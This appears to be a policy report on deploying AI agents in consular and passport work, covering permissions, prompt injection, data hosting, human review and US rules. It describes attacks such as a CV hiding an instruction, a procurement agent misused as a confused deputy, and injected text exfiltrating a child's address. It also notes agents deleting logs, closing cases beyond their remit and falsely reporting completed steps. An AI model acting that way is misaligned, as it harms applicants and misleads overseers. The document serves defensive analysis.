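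An AI agent that gets 1% of cases wrong may repeat a single mistake, such as mishandling every applicant with two surnames, whereas twenty officials with the same error rate will tend to make different mistakes. Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme similarly repeated one flawed income calculation, though it didn't use modern AI. If the agent handled 10,000 applicants, 100 people with two surnames would get the same wrong result, which may amount to discrimination. Once somebody notices the pattern, though, the office can search for all 100 cases and fix the cause once, which is rarely possible with 100 unrelated human errors.

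## What data and systems should an agent be able to reach?

An agent saves work mainly because it can reach several systems, but every permission adds to the harm it can do. In the lost-passport case, an agent that can only read the passport register leaves most of the work to an official. If it can also cancel passports, charge fees and write to other governments, it can finish the case alone, but anyone who gains control of it can use those same permissions. A consular agent should therefore have access to only one case at a time, and conventional software should block serious changes until an official approves them.

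### What consular files contain

Consular files hold some of the most sensitive information a government has about its citizens. The US Department of State's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2023), a legally required public notice, lists records of arrests, deaths, kidnappings, missing persons and evacuations. The files also cover abused or abandoned children, custody disputes and people who have asked for refuge in an embassy. They can include fingerprints, case notes, passenger lists and letters from relatives.

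An agent could have a good reason to use almost any of this information, and a leak could endanger different people in each case.

| Data | Why an agent might need it | Who a leak could endanger |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | To match a traveller to her record | A traveller whose passport an impostor wants |
| Location | To assign people to an evacuation bus | Someone hiding from kidnappers or soldiers |
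| Family | To contact next of kin | A parent or child hiding from a violent relative |
| Health | To find medicine or a hospital | Someone whose condition carries a stigma or a penalty locally |
| Detention | To arrange a visit or a lawyer | A prisoner who has told the consul about mistreatment |

The State Department lists at least 40 kinds of permitted disclosure. In a crisis, staff may share information with airlines, foreign governments, aid groups and private individuals who can help. They may also tell a person's relatives without written consent if that person is in an emergency, cannot consent and would benefit.

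Applying these conditions takes judgement, and sometimes more data. Suppose a father writes during an evacuation to ask which hotel his daughter is in. An agent that sees only the evacuation list may tell him. If it could also read custody files, it might find that a court has barred him from contacting her. But that access would let an agent that answers strangers' emails read every custody file. It would be safer to give the agent a tool that reports only whether a restriction exists, and passes the request to an official if one does.

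### Five categories of risk

The six agencies behind the Australian Cyber Security Centre guidance sort the security risks of agents into five categories:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than its task requires. For example, a calendar assistant can read everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person using it.
- **Design and configuration:** someone has set the system up badly. In one scenario, a customer support agent checks permissions only when it starts. An attacker who breaks into its scheduling component can then use its access to accounts, and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.
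- **Behaviour:** an agent does something its designers didn't intend, by itself or because someone manipulates it. A dishonest employee asks an agent that installs security updates to "clean up" the firewall logs too, and it deletes them.
- **Structure:** a fault spreads between connected agents and tools. One agent invents a fact, for example, and the next treats it as true.
- **Accountability:** several agents each handle part of a payment or a record change, and nobody can establish which one caused the mistake.

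The agencies' scenarios are invented, and they do not estimate how often such failures happen. The categories also overlap. For example, the agencies class the deleted firewall logs as a behaviour risk, but the agent could not have deleted them if its permissions had covered only the software it was updating. Limiting access is useful against all five categories of risk, because it reduces the damage even when nobody has foreseen the cause.

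### How an outsider can misuse a trusted agent

In the agencies' procurement scenario, an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews these permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses. The attacker has no right to approve payments, so they send the agent carefully worded requests that get it to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

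Security specialists call a trusted program a "confused deputy" when someone with fewer access rights tricks it into using its rights for them. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password or break into a payment system.

The logs look legitimate because they accurately show that the procurement agent approved a payment with valid credentials and within its permissions, as they would on a normal day. Software that looks for unusual logins would find none. To detect the fraud, someone would have to compare the payment with a record the agent cannot change, such as a separate copy of the contract, or trace the request back to the tool it came from. Logs that record only the agent's name would also be poor evidence for anyone seeking redress.

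A passport office could create the same weakness with a tool that looks up flight times. Flight times are not sensitive, but if the agent that reads them can also cancel passports, whoever controls the tool may be able to get a passport cancelled. The office should therefore judge a tool's danger by what the agents that read its output can do, as well as by the data it holds.

### Why prompt injection is hard to prevent

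An attacker may not need to break into anything if the agent reads messages from the public. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of software that scores job applications. A candidate with no direct access to the software hides an instruction in a CV, and the model follows it instead of assessing the CV.

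In SQL injection, the older attack in the title, an attacker types a database command into a web form field meant for ordinary information, such as a name. Developers can prevent this by sending commands and information to the database separately, so that the database never runs what a user typed as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives its owner's instructions and the candidate's CV as one stream of text and predicts what text should come next. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and calls language models "inherently confusable".

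Developers can make prompt injection harder by marking outside text as data or by training models to prioritize their owner's instructions. Filters that block known phrases are weaker, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. David C warns buyers about products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether.

He recommends assuming that an attack will sometimes succeed and limiting what the agent could then do. He cites a rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more rights than that person. Under this rule, an agent reading a traveller's email could do only what she could do herself on the embassy's website, so it couldn't issue a travel document unless she could, whatever her email contains.

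According to The Record, a cyber security news site, the person who proposed this rule acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". It would especially affect consular work, because most of what a consulate reads comes from outside, including police reports, hospital letters and messages from relatives. The agent could still prepare cases, but an official would have to approve any step that the sender couldn't take themselves. Waiting for approval seems reasonable in routine passport work, but the delay could be dangerous in an evacuation.

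### What the defences can and can't do

Least privilege is easier to apply if an office sets permissions for each step instead of for the whole job. The invented lost-passport case might look like this:

| Step | What the agent can read | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Find the traveller | Her message and a few possible records | Nothing |
| Prepare the case | Her record and documents | A draft |
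| Cancel the stolen passport | The draft an official approved | That passport, for ten minutes after approval |
| Arrange collection | Her name, flight date and nearest consulate | One appointment |

The ten-minute permission is an example of just-in-time access. It limits how much an attacker could do, but it doesn't ensure that the official approved the right cancellation. Somebody also has to maintain these rules as systems change, which is one reason organisations give agents broad access.

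The Government of Canada advises departments to make agents read-only by default where possible and to let them edit or act only for the step that needs it. This protects records from unwanted changes, but not from disclosure. If an agent can read a custody file and also send emails or open web pages, an instruction hidden in a message could make it pass on a child's address. An agent that reads both sensitive files and messages from strangers should therefore be unable to send anything out without approval.

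The six agencies want each agent to have its own identity, with its own digital keys and an entry in a register. Systems would reject any unregistered agent. If ten agents share a login, the office can't tell which of them opened a file, and it can't shut one out without stopping the other nine. But a separate identity doesn't prevent the procurement fraud, in which the genuine agent acts on behalf of the wrong person.

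Checking permissions at every action fixes the problem in the customer support scenario, where the agent relied on checks made when it started. The check should cover the person making the request as well as the agent. In the firewall scenario, this would have shown that the employee had no right to delete logs. It won't catch an employee who has that right and abuses it, so the agencies recommend holding requests to delete logs until a person has reviewed them.

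Isolation means keeping agents and systems apart so that a problem in one doesn't spread to others. One agent could read incoming messages while another, which never sees them, updates records. If the first agent passes the second a free-text summary, an instruction hidden in a message may be included in it. Passing only fixed fields, such as a passport number and a request type from a short list, would be safer. An attacker could still supply somebody else's passport number, so conventional software would have to check that it belongs to the sender.

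An office can also limit how many files an agent opens each day. An office that handles 10,000 lost passports a year over 250 working days needs about 40 files a day. With a limit of 60, an attacker who went unnoticed for three days could see at most 180 files instead of the whole archive. The limit would be too low in a crisis, when several hundred people might ask for help in a day, so a named official, but not the agent, should be able to raise it for a fixed period.

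### Canada's rule of bounded autonomy

Under Canada's principle of bounded autonomy, officials must ask what harm could result before they give an agent access to anything. They should label each agent with its level of permission, such as "draft only", and show users a short, plain-language list of what it can and can't do. They can widen its permissions gradually as they gain experience, and should reassess the risks whenever its tools, data or scope change. If an agent can create other agents to do part of its work, someone must be accountable for those too. The guide's scenario of the drafting agent that closed cases illustrates that a label alone doesn't restrict an agent.

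In the Canadian guide's second case study, an agent scans documents. In the version that goes wrong, it follows instructions hidden in them and exposes sensitive information. In the safer version, staff design the agent to ignore any instructions it reads, but David C's argument implies that this can fail. The other safeguards are more dependable because they don't rely on the model. The agent has read-only access, can take only a few actions, such as adding a tag or creating an alert, and can't share anything externally by default. It also scans only approved sources, but a consulate couldn't adopt this restriction because anyone in trouble must be able to write to it.

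The guide lets each department decide how narrow the limits should be. That is sensible, since a translation agent and a passport agent need different limits, but it means two departments could both claim bounded autonomy while giving their agents very different powers.

### How Diia.AI handles personal data

Many governments want to use a foreign company's model without giving that company their citizens' data. Ukraine says it has managed this with Diia.AI, which uses Google's Gemini. Digital State UA's *Diia.AI* describes how the system handles a request. The user logs in and writes what she wants. A filter removes names, addresses, document numbers and other identifiers before the request reaches Gemini. Gemini works out which service she needs and what information the service requires. Diia's own software then fills in her personal data and produces the document.

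The model therefore never handles the amount on an income certificate. The OECD also reports that data from state registers does not go to the cloud. But Digital State UA's article comes from an industry alliance and relies on Kitsoft, the company that helped build the system. It describes what the filter should do and includes no independent test of how well it works.

The official promises also vary in strength:

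- In February 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, in *Ukrainian cyber resilience in focus* (2026), said that the model processes requests but does not store user data.
- In March, it said in *A global case study from Google* (2026) that the AI has no access to "raw" personal data.
- In May, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine said that personal data doesn't enter the "public" Gemini model and that Diia processes it only within its own secure perimeter.

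The February promise would allow a system to send Google every user's name, as long as the model did not store it. The May promise is much stronger, and keeping it depends on the filter. The ministry reported that 20,000 users sent 64,000 messages in the first two weeks. If one in ten contained an identifier and the filter missed 1% of those, 64 messages with identifiers would have reached Gemini. The ministry has not published the actual rate.

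Removing names may not be enough either, because a message about a daughter arrested yesterday outside a particular embassy could still identify her. Diia.AI can discard most such details because the model only has to recognise which service someone wants. An agent handling a consular case may need those details to judge how urgent the case is. A ministry could therefore copy Diia's design for an agent that issues certificates, but not for one that handles casework.

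A ministry that needs a model to read whole files can run one on its own equipment. Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud brings on-premise Gemini AI to Singapore* describes a version of Gemini that runs this way and a cloud service that does all its processing within Singapore. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation says in *Artificial Intelligence in courts and Diia* that the country is working on its own language model for Diia. Running a model locally reduces the need to trust a supplier with data, but Gray Swan's results for open-weight models suggest that it doesn't make the agent behave better.

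### Consular archives on a supplier's servers

Hosting also affects which governments can demand the data. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, an American supplier can't refuse a request in a criminal investigation merely because the data are stored abroad. A ministry may have to rely on the supplier to contest such a demand, or even to tell the ministry about it.

International law gives consular files special protection. The 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, as published by Turkey's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, defines consular archives as including a post's papers, correspondence, films, tapes and registers. South Africa's *Diplomatic Immunities and Privileges Act, 2001* reproduces Article 33, which makes the archives "inviolable at all times and wherever they may be", so the host country may not search or seize them. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Diplomatic and consular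 law*, this protection extends to electronic files.

It is less clear which countries have to respect it when the files are on a private company's servers. The Tallinn Manual, a leading study of international law in cyberspace, reports that its experts disagreed about whether the duty binds every country or only the one that hosts the consulate. *The rules disconnected from territorial integrity*, a chapter on the parallel treaty for embassies, argues that other countries may not spy on diplomatic data in transit but may spy on stored data. Austria, by contrast, said in 2024 that electronic archives are inviolable wherever they are.

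Because of this disagreement, the legal protection of a consulate's files can depend on where the consulate is. A European consulate in New York that uses an American cloud company has a strong case against an American demand for its files, because the United States is the host country. The same government's consulate in Cairo, using the same company, has a weaker case because the United States is a third country there. According to the newsletter Ambassador at Large, no court has yet tested diplomatic immunity in cyberspace, so a ministry can't be confident of winning either case.

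An agent adds further uncertainty by creating new copies. A consulate's file is plainly part of its archive, but because the treaty refers to the archives of the consular post, a lawyer could dispute whether the agent's logs, or a copy in the ministry's central database, belong to that archive.

Some governments have negotiated stronger protection. Estonia keeps copies of state data in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, which is inviolable under an agreement between the two countries, according to Law School Policy Review (2024). Austria points out that such an agreement binds only the countries that sign it. It also would not deter a criminal. Encryption helps protect stored files if only the ministry holds the keys. But a model normally has to work on readable text, so whoever runs it may be able to see whatever the agent sends.

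The United States has less reason to worry about foreign suppliers, since the largest cloud companies are American. The State Department changed its notice on consular records in 2023 partly because it was moving the records to cloud storage. It may also keep some medical records on Amazon's and Microsoft's government clouds. For most other foreign ministries, these companies would be foreign suppliers.

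### Gaps in US privacy guidance

US agencies have little central guidance on protecting personal data when they use AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress, convened 12 experts who identified ten privacy risks. Two of these matter particularly for agents. One is aggregation, in which AI combines separate facts to reveal something none of them shows alone. The other is secondary use, in which an agency uses data that it collected for a different purpose.

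GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) with ten challenges that experts raised. OMB had fully addressed two, staff skills and the expansion of AI systems with privacy protections, and partly addressed the other eight. It had not specified how to store sensitive data separately, how to test a model on sensitive data without exposing it, or which privacy risks agencies should consider when they update their policies.

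The experts were also concerned about "routine uses", the disclosures that US privacy law allows without a person's consent if the agency has announced them. The State Department's list contains at least 40. When officials handle requests one at a time, their judgement and limited time restrict how many disclosures they make under such a broad list. An agent could make thousands of permitted disclosures in a day, so an agency should decide separately which ones an agent may make.

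GAO examined guidance, not the systems agencies run, so its findings do not show that any agency has leaked data. The experts met in January 2025, and their list mainly covers what AI might reveal or infer. The gaps may be wider for agents, which can also send and change data.

GAO recommended that OMB give examples of known privacy risks and provide guidance or share information on the eight remaining challenges. OMB did not comment on the draft, and GAO lists both recommendations as open. One of the gaps directly affects the State Department's plan to let employees build their own agents. OMB tells agencies to protect privacy when they buy AI but has set no clear privacy rules for AI they develop themselves.

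## Can human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of an agent's mistakes, but in recent experiments they missed many, often while feeling confident. An official's approval is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds, particularly if the queue is long and the official sees little beyond the agent's own summary. To review a case properly, an official needs:

- enough time to read the file as well as the summary
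- enough competence to handle the case without the agent
- independent information, such as the original police report or a call to the traveller
- the authority to refuse what the agent proposes
- no penalty for refusing

An office can meet the last condition in its written rules but not in practice. If managers rate officials by the number of cases they close, an official who stops to check a doubtful passport cancellation hurts their own rating.

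### Do officials trust software too much?

Human reviewers do not always catch an agent's mistakes. Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran experiments in the Netherlands in which people read a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, but they may still have followed bad advice from both.

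In their second experiment, the researchers found selective acceptance, meaning that participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This happened whether the prediction came from software or a person. When they repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, they found neither automation bias nor selective acceptance. They suggested that a recent scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits had made officials more alert. If so, that alertness may fade.

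In *'Just like I thought'*, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They followed its recommendations when these matched their own intuition, and explanations did not affect their trust. An experienced consular officer may likewise reject an absurd suggestion from an agent. But if the officer already suspects a traveller who has lost three passports, and the agent wrongly recommends refusing her a fourth, the officer is unlikely to catch the mistake.

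Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, on tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When professionals did tasks close to their real work, researchers found much weaker automation bias or none. That is encouraging for passport offices, though an agent's work over 20 steps is harder to check than a single recommendation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so an office would have to measure it in its own staff.

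### Experiments with language models and agents

The test closest to government casework concerned the US food benefits programme SNAP. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles on 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. These caseworkers help people apply but don't decide applications. A control group of 31 answered without suggestions. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers controlled how many of the suggestions were right.

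| Accuracy of the chatbot | Accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53% to 73% | 57% |
| 80% to 93% | 73% |
| 96% to 100% | 76% |

The chatbot helped caseworkers on average, but its wrong suggestions cut their accuracy by two-thirds on the easy questions, where the control group did best. Many caseworkers evidently gave up answers they would have got right on their own.

Caseworkers also rejected good advice. With a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly, compared with 22% without help. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Reviewers of a very accurate agent can therefore add errors as well as remove them. The caseworkers had no access to the manuals and search engines they would normally use, so the figures may understate their accuracy at work.

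In two other experiments, people were also better at accepting an AI's correct answers than at rejecting its wrong ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had right, but did not significantly raise it on questions the AI had wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who read a language model's explanations agreed with 84.2% of correct predictions but recovered from only 16.2% of wrong ones. People who saw the AI's estimated probability instead recovered from 37.5% of wrong predictions, although that difference could be due to chance.

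Reviewers may do better if the AI's conclusion is hidden from them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with an AI assistant in cases where the model was not very confident. Some saw the evidence the assistant had gathered but not its verdict. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and did not fall where it was wrong. A passport office could copy this by showing an official the two photographs and the police report before revealing the agent's verdict on whether they match. The official would still rely on the agent to find the right documents.

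Finished work from an agent is harder to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects (39%), even though the researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

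Reviewers who take more time and have more skill seem to catch more mistakes. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went on the repair. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but these percentages are rough because there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that an office should choose reviewers who know passport work over those who know the software.

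A better display may not solve the problem either. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people checking an agent that uses a web browser. In one case, the agent logged that it had added three items to a food order, and the participant believed it, although the basket held only two. The researchers later designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy.

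The food order shows why a reviewer needs information that doesn't come from the agent. Similarly, if a consular agent falsely claimed to have notified every passenger, an official could catch this by checking the record of sent messages, but not by reading the agent's own log.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must supervise agents while they work, because reviewing only the output does not reliably reveal errors. This makes sense for irreversible steps, such as sending a cancellation to foreign border posts, but supervising a whole case this way could take an official as long as doing the work themselves.

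None of these experiments tested officials reviewing an agent's real cases. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds the same gap across the field, where most research uses artificial checking tasks or is purely conceptual. A ministry therefore can't use a published detection rate to estimate how many of an agent's mistakes its own officials would catch.

### Can a review requirement make things worse?

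It can, according to Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green, who works on algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies and argues as follows:

1. Governments want to use algorithms that can harm people, and they require human oversight to prevent the harm.
2. Oversight prevents harm only if people can recognise and correct the algorithm's mistakes.
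3. The evidence suggests that people can't do this well enough.
4. The requirement therefore leaves a faulty algorithm in place while making it look safe to adopt.
5. It also lets agencies and suppliers avoid accountability, because a person was supposed to be checking.

The fourth step depends on what a government would have done without the review requirement. A reviewer who catches most of an agent's errors makes people safer if the ministry would have bought the agent anyway. But if the ministry bought it only because someone would be checking its work, the requirement is partly responsible for the errors that get through. A useful test is whether the ministry would run the agent without a reviewer. If it wouldn't, because the agent wrongly cancels too many passports, two minutes of an official's time is unlikely to make the agent safe enough to use.

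Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that any human review works. The public would then examine this case through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. A foreign ministry that wanted an agent to cancel passports would have to publish evidence such as how many wrong cancellations its officials caught in a trial.

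Later research gives some reason to doubt the third step. Professionals doing familiar work show less automation bias than online workers, and the fact-checking experiment suggests that the way an office presents a case can help. But the hidden defects in the programming study support Green, as does the finding that wrong suggestions made caseworkers' answers worse.

Another objection is that governments should improve human review instead of giving it a smaller role. Green's proposal allows for this. An agency could train its reviewers, give them more time and redesign their screens, as long as it showed that these changes worked before relying on the reviewers. This requirement seems fair, because testing reviewers with planted errors would cost little compared with the system itself.

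Public approval is harder to arrange for software that can change at short notice, as StateChat did. Evidence about how well people catch one model's mistakes may not apply to the next model, but a full public review of every update would take far too long. An agency could seek approval for both the system and a testing procedure, then publish new test results whenever the model changes.

### What it takes to review 500,000 cases

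Suppose an agency handles 500,000 cases a year and an official spends two minutes reviewing each one. The reviews would take about 16,700 hours, the work of roughly ten full-time staff. If the agent gets 2% of cases wrong, it makes 10,000 errors. If reviewers catch 70% of them, 3,000 still get through. These numbers are invented but not pessimistic. If reviewers caught only 39%, as in the programming study, about 6,100 errors would get through.

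Two minutes is also a short time to review a case. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites a US state where experienced caseworkers needed just under five minutes to check only the income in a food benefits case. At five minutes per case, the agency would need about 25 reviewers.

Reviewers can also overrule the agent when it is right. If they did so in 1% of the 490,000 correct cases, they would create 4,900 new errors. The review would then reduce the number of errors only from 10,000 to 7,900.

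The agency could instead review the riskiest cases for longer, along with a random sample of the others. The table assumes that a ten-minute review catches 90% of errors, and it ignores errors that reviewers create. Every row except the last also assumes that the riskiest 50,000 cases contain 60% of the agent's errors and the riskiest 95,000 contain 80%. The last row assumes that the risk scores are no better than chance.

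| What officials review | Hours a year | Errors that still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Every case, for 2 minutes | 16,700 | 3,000 |
| Riskiest 50,000 and 5,000 others, for 10 minutes | 9,200 | about 4,600 |
| Riskiest 95,000 and 5,000 others, for 10 minutes | 16,700 | about 2,800 |
| The same 55,000 as in row two, with useless risk scores | 9,200 | about 9,000 |

Targeted review saves almost half the staff time shown in the second row, but it lets more errors through. With the same ten staff, it does slightly better than a quick review of every case. If the risk scores are useless, it does very badly, and officials would have trouble noticing because they see only the cases scored as riskiest.

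The agency needs the random sample to learn how well its risk scores work. Among the 5,000 sampled cases from outside the riskiest group, officials would find about 40 errors if the scores were good and about 90 if they were useless. That suggests about 3,600 or 8,100 errors among all 450,000 cases outside that group. Reviewing the sample would catch very few of them.

Telling reviewers where to look also helps. Chohlas-Wood simulated reviews of food benefit cases before payment, using federal records of past errors. Reviewing cases by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the scores with AI flags that pointed to specific discrepancies, such as wages that didn't match a payslip. The advantage held under a wide range of assumptions. However, in the simulation, the AI had an 80% chance of flagging each error visible in the file, and nobody has yet shown that a real system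 can do this. The AI also couldn't flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned.

### A disagreement among US officials

*Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that two US officials took opposite positions on human review in October 2026. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said. He wants agents to do the work and report back.

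Under Rojas's conditions, agents should have minimal privileges and a minimal role. They should run without a person only if the agency has analysed its networks, manages risk well and keeps a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside. The agency should also monitor its networks and tools continuously.

Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, favours keeping humans in the loop. He said AI already poses a real threat to security, and compared using it to giving a child a gun: "you are still responsible for the consequences".

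The workload calculation supports Rojas if a human in the loop means an official approving everything. The State Department has promised to review every automated decision, and it could face the same shortage of staff. But Rojas's safeguards are mainly about security. They limit what an agent can access, and would not reveal that it had put a harmful drainage scheme on the fast track for environmental review. Staffing cuts also weaken his alternative, because people have to read the monitoring reports and act on them.

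Phogat's comparison is a good reason to keep someone responsible for an agent, but it doesn't show that a reviewer would notice the agent's mistakes. An agency could keep a human in the loop, as he demands, but give that person 300 cases a day, which is too many to review properly.

### Fatigue, lost skills and automation drift

Canada's guide on agents tells departments to plan how much oversight an agent will need, who will provide it and how to deal with reviewer fatigue. In the invented agency, one case in 50 is wrong, so a reviewer who spends two minutes on each case sees an average of one error every 100 minutes. If a better agent cut the error rate to 0.2%, the reviewer would see one error about every 17 hours, or roughly every two working days. Fewer people would suffer from errors, but reviewers would find it harder to stay alert for those that remained.

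Reviewers can also lose the skills they need. The Government of Canada warns that staff who hand over decisions to agents become less practised at core tasks and slower to notice when something is wrong. It treats maintaining those skills as a precondition for meaningful oversight. The problem may take years to appear, because an agent's first reviewers will usually have done the job by hand. They can recognise a suspicious police report, for example, because they have read hundreds. Later reviewers may miss it if they have read only the agent's summaries.

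The guide defines automation drift as a gradual change in how a system behaves, or in how people use it, until it no longer matches the original design or approved scope. An embassy might introduce a ranking of urgent messages as a suggestion. Staff under pressure could then start working down the list without reading the messages further down. After a few months, the ranking could determine who gets help, although nobody approved that. The Government of Canada notes that such overreliance can develop even when the AI's output is trustworthy. Managers therefore have to monitor their staff as well as the agent.

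One warning sign is a fall in the share of an agent's proposals that officials change. If that share drops from 5% to 0.5%, the agent may have improved or the officials may have stopped checking its work, and the approval records alone can't show which.

### Alternatives to reviewing every case

A supervisor can test how well reviewers catch an agent's mistakes by adding cases with known errors to their queue. If the reviewers find 140 out of 200, they catch about 70% of such errors, give or take six percentage points. The supervisor has to remove the planted cases before they take effect, and vary them so that reviewers don't learn to recognise them.

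Test errors are probably better for measuring attention than for maintaining it. In the programming study, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed in the task just before. With one correct task in between, they caught one of 11. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the effect of a warning can wear off quickly.

Sampling costs less than full review and can be much more thorough. US states already draw a random sample of food benefit cases every month. Auditors re-examine the files, interview recipients again and collect new information, so they can find income missing from the original file. But sampling after a decision can't prevent a mistake from affecting the people in the sampled cases. An office can reopen a visa refusal it finds was wrong, but it can't undo the effect of a passport cancellation on someone already stopped at a border. Actions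 like that still need approval in advance.

Alerts draw reviewers' attention to visible errors, and the programmers readily identified faulty code when an automatic check failed. But alerts cover only the problems someone thought to look for. The hidden defects passed every check, and many of the programmers took that as a sign that the work was correct. An office that introduces alerts should therefore keep sampling the cases that don't trigger one.

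A second AI model could check every case without getting tired, but the first agent's output can mislead it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false claim from an earlier screening can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence. Hiding the first agent's conclusion from the second model could reduce this risk, but the experiments also showed that suppressing the influence of earlier claims can remove helpful corrections.

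People and models may also notice different problems. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes laboratory teams of one person and several AI agents. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made scientific sense. The person detected only 12% to 26% of the errors that one group of agents made. In a passport office, a second model could compare every number and date in the file, and an official could judge whether the traveller's story is plausible.

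Processing some cases by hand is the most expensive option per case, but it keeps officials in practice. If the invented agency did this for 1% of its cases, at 30 minutes each, it would need 2,500 hours a year, or about one and a half staff. The officials should reach their own answer before they see the agent's. Otherwise the agency would be measuring how often they agree with the agent, which it was trying to avoid.

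## What do laws and government rules require?

Most binding rules on automated decisions were written before AI agents were widely used, but they usually apply when an agent makes or strongly influences a serious decision about a person. The rules differ on when an official must be involved. They are also unclear about small steps, such as rejecting a form as incomplete, which can leave a traveller stranded just as a formal refusal can.

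How much a rule helps someone affected by a government's use of AI depends partly on who can enforce it. A law such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights they can enforce through a regulator or a court. The main American and Canadian rules on government AI are internal. They bind officials, but people generally can't sue just because an official broke one. Most of what governments have written specifically about agents is non-binding advice.

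### High-impact AI in the United States

The main US rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the director of the Office of Management and Budget. Under this memorandum, AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on things such as a person's rights, safety or access to critical government services.

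Agencies must presume that 15 groups of uses are high-impact. Several are close to consular work:

- risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter the country, including for immigration, asylum and travel approval
- people's ability to apply for critical federal services, and decisions on their requests
- emergency services
- translation that directly informs an agency's decision

Visa screening is on the list. The list does not mention passports, but a citizen stranded abroad could argue convincingly that an emergency travel document is a critical service. The list also includes decisions about federal employees' pay and promotion, and StateChat's planned role in choosing promotion panels comes close to that.

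An agency can rebut the presumption that its AI is high-impact in writing, for example by explaining that officials base their decisions on other evidence. Adding a human reviewer isn't enough on its own, because AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. This rule is sensible because reviewers miss many errors.

The memorandum does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. It may therefore not apply to the State Department's planned rules-based module for low-risk passports, even though that module could handle millions of applications, but it would apply to a language model that handled a hundred.

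For high-impact AI, agencies must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before launch and plan how to reduce its risks.
2. Complete an impact assessment. A colleague who did not help develop the system reviews it, and the official who accepts the risk signs it.
3. Monitor the system for harmful effects and unexpected changes.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
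6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
7. Let users and the public comment, where appropriate.

None of these practices requires an official to approve each decision, so an agency could let an AI agent reject applications for travel documents if it tested and monitored the agent, trained its staff and offered a way to appeal.

A small, short pilot is exempt from the practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt out where possible, and staff still apply the practices where practicable. The officer can also waive a practice that would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". During an evacuation, for example, the State Department could plausibly argue that a full impact assessment would delay help. The officer must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify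 it every year and normally publish a summary. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

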